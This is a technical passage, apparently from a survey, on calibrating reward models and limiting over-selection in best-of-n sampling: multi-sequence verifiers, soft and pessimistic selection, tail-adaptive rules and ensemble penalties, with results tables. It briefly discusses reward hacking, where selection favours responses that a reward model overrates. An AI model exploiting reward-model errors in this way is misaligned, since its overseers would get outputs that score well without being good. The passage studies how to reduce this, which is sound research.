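Better calibration in these experiments didn't always mean better selection. BetaPRM, a process reward model that predicts a distribution for each success probability, had a worse ECE than the uncorrected model (0.286 compared with 0.257) but slightly higher best-of-16 accuracy (55.7% compared with 55.0%). The accuracy difference could be due to chance, since results for single benchmarks often varied by about a point between training runs.

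### Scoring all the candidates together

A reward model normally scores each response separately, but the other responses to the same prompt also contain information. In the second section's example, the number of high scores among 16 responses showed whether the prompt was A or B. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that uses such information.

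A language model first writes n solutions to a maths problem. The verifier passes the language model's internal representations of all n final answers through a small network, which can compare each answer with all the others and, separately, with those that are mathematically equivalent. The verifier also receives the share of solutions that agree with each answer. It averages its predictions for equivalent answers, then converts the averages into probabilities that the answers are correct.

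Kim and colleagues trained and tested it on solutions from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 64 solutions per problem, its squared error on problems from the AIME competition was about half that of a small network that scored answers one at a time. On another competition, AMC12, its best-of-64 accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

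A version of the new network that received only one solution at a time did no better than the small network, so the improvement came from comparing solutions, not from the new design.

Kim and colleagues attribute the better selection to better calibration. But squared error also depends on resolution, and the selected answer changes only if the ranking changes. The higher best-of-64 accuracy must therefore come from better separating right answers from wrong ones. In the terms used above, the verifier reduces variation among answers that would otherwise have the same score.

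The verifier was also better calibrated than the alternatives on the answers it selected, which is the calibration that matters for stating an expected reward. A second version scores intermediate answers while the language model is still writing, and stops all 64 solutions once one answer's predicted probability passes a threshold. On the MATH problems, this version reached the highest accuracy of the one-at-a-time verifiers with less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model generates).

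Simple voting doesn't use the comparison as well. One common rule adds up the scores of equivalent answers and picks the answer with the highest total. On one problem where only one of 16 solutions was correct, the small network gave that solution the highest score, but the voting rule didn't pick it because no other solution reached the same answer. Voting also depends on recognising equivalent answers. When Kim and colleagues replaced the equivalence check with random guesses, the voting rule's best-of-64 accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. The accuracy of their verifier, which they had retrained with the faulty check, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

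The verifier needs access to the language model's internal representations, and it had a consistent advantage only with 16 or more solutions. Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where many solutions can share a final answer, a simple form of agreement that essays lack.

### Limiting how hard the system selects

If the highest-scoring responses are bad, a system can also reduce the damage by selecting less aggressively, most simply by limiting n. As the previous section described, Gui and colleagues chose a limit on half of the prompts and checked it on the other half. To test this as a remedy, they applied the limit only if, on the first half, the four highest-scoring responses were less accurate than the full set of 32. Otherwise, they kept n = 32.

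The limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. On the six of 65 pairings where the top four responses were worse than average, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. These six account for the entire average gain, since 6/65 of 9.2 is 0.85. In four of them the best n was 1, so the main benefit came from not using the reward model.

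Limiting n reduces the damage from calibration errors at the top of the reward model's ranking, because best-of-n then selects top-ranked responses less often. It can't improve how well the reward model separates good responses from bad ones.

#### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n keeps all the candidates but chooses among them at random, with higher chances for higher scores. In the version that Gui and colleagues tested, a response with rank u within its prompt has a probability proportional to

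$$e^{\lambda u}.$$

With λ = 0, every response is equally likely to be chosen. With 32 candidates, the top-ranked one is chosen about 22% of the time at λ = 8 and 86% at λ = 64. Because the rule uses ranks, strictly increasing recalibration doesn't affect it. A version that used scores instead would depend on the size of the scores.

Gui and colleagues chose λ on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. On the six failing pairings, soft best-of-n gained 9.2 points, the same as limiting n did. Over all 65 pairings, it gained 0.68 points, which implies a loss of about 0.2 points per pairing on the other 59. The overall difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

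HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the best strength of selection by solving an equation instead of trying a list of values. It converts the scores to ranks and uses labelled responses to find where the slope of the true reward is zero. For the soft rule above, this slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda} = \text{Cov}_\lambda\big(Q(u),\, u\big).$$

V is the average true reward of the chosen response, and the covariance uses the selection probabilities at the current λ. Selecting more strongly helps as long as true reward and rank are positively related among the responses that the rule already favours. A solution to the equation isn't always the best setting. If the response curve falls from the start, the best λ is zero and there may be no positive solution. A curve with several peaks can have several solutions.

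#### Pessimistic selection

InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious rule from Huang and colleagues whose regret matches their lower bound, limits how much more likely any response becomes. Let w be a response's density ratio relative to the base policy. The ideal version of the rule maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w\,S] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w^2],$$

where w must average 1. The first term is the average score of the chosen response. The second penalises large density ratios, because these let rare scoring errors dominate the result. Setting the derivative to zero gives

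$$w = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{S - \lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here λ is a cut-off that makes w average 1. Responses that score below the cut-off are never returned. Above it, the density ratio grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

The algorithm draws candidates from the base policy and accepts them with probabilities based on these weights. More candidates bring the result closer to the ideal policy, and a large n does no harm because that policy depends on β, not n.

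Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using one reward model and several base policies. With best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the scores of the selected answers stayed high. With the pessimistic rule, accuracy didn't fall as n grew, and the scores stopped rising at a level that depended on β.

The next table shows these methods applied to the example with the faulty top 1%. The soft and pessimistic rules have as many candidates as they need.

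| Selection rule | Mean true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-256 on raw scores | 0.54 |
| Best-of-14, the best n | 0.87 |
| Soft best-of-n by rank, λ = 15 | 0.86 |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.015 | 0.89 |
| Best-of-256 after isotonic regression | 0.90 |
| Best-of-256 after binning into 100 bins | 0.98 |

These settings are close to ideal because the true rewards are known. With a poorly chosen β, such as 0.0002, pessimistic selection returns a response from the faulty top 1% three-quarters of the time, and the mean true reward falls to 0.62. Recalibration does best in the table because it corrects the fault directly, but it needs the most labels from the top of the ranking.

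#### Adjusting the caution to the tail of the scores

Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method by Hsu, Lei and Chen, uses only the scores to adjust how cautious selection is. According to Gui and colleagues, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses that estimate to set a rule somewhere between optimistic and pessimistic selection. A heavy tail calls for more caution because very high scores are then more likely to be errors.

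The tail estimate, called the Hill estimate, is calculated by dividing each of the top few scores by the highest score below that group, then averaging the natural logarithms of the ratios. If the top three scores are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, the estimate is 1.39, which indicates a heavy tail. If the top three are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 and the next is still 1, the estimate is 0.18, which indicates a lighter tail.

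This method needs no labels, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the extreme ones belong to excellent or bad responses. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a different measure of the spread of the highest scores predicted failures no better than guessing. They couldn't compare Best-of-Tails or InferenceTimePessimism with the limit on n, because their data lacked some of the inputs these methods need.

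Soft, pessimistic and tail-adaptive selection all limit how far the selected responses shift from the base policy, but none of them can separate good responses from bad ones with the same score.

### Lowering scores that are uncertain

Another approach is to lower the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is one sign of likely error, since the models tend to differ more on unfamiliar responses. Penalizing it can reduce the damage from distribution shift. When two responses have the same average score but the models agree on only one of them, the penalty can also rank that one higher.

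The Bayesian process reward model from Qiao and colleagues works this way. It has 20 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. To keep the heads different, each also includes a fixed random network. The final score is a weighted average of the heads' scores, with weights that come from two steps:

1. A further network, trained on held-out data, gives more weight to the heads that are likely to be accurate for the partial solution at hand.
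2. The method multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where r is that head's score, so lower scores count for more.

Suppose there are three heads with equal weights after the first step. A response they score at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 gets a final score of 0.72. A response they score at 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 has the same average but gets a final score of 0.61, so it would lose to a response that every head scores at 0.70.

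| Process reward model | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single model | 55.0% |
| Plain average of the heads | 55.4% |
| Without the first step | 55.9% |
| Without the second step | 55.7% |
| Full method | 56.5% |

Qiao and colleagues' full method also reduced the ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. When they trained the first-step network on labels from the language model under test, the ECE fell to 0.126, but accuracy rose only to 56.8%. As with BetaPRM, calibration changed a lot but selection changed little.

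The second step only lowers scores, so it can increase the error where the reward model's scores are already too low. The best strength also differed between benchmarks, and Qiao and colleagues list the need to set it by hand as a limitation.

A method called caution replaces the ensemble with an error model, which is trained on typical responses to predict the reward model's output or internal features. The error model predicts poorly on unusual responses, and the method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this prediction error. The penalty therefore addresses distribution shift, but it doesn't correct for familiar kinds of responses that the reward model has always overrated.

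Ensembles have a similar blind spot, because their members can share errors. Suppose each model's error on a response has a variance of 1, of which half is common to all the models and half is independent. Averaging M models leaves a variance of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{M}.$$

With 20 models, the typical error falls from 1 to 0.72, and no number of models can bring it below 0.71. Disagreement between models reflects only the independent half. If all of them overrate confident wrong answers by the same amount, their scores match and the penalty is zero.

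The 20 heads in Qiao and colleagues' method are especially likely to make the same errors, because they share training data and a language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Shared errors become more harmful in best-of-n as n grows, because a response that every model overrates keeps its high score while the penalty for disagreement removes competing responses.
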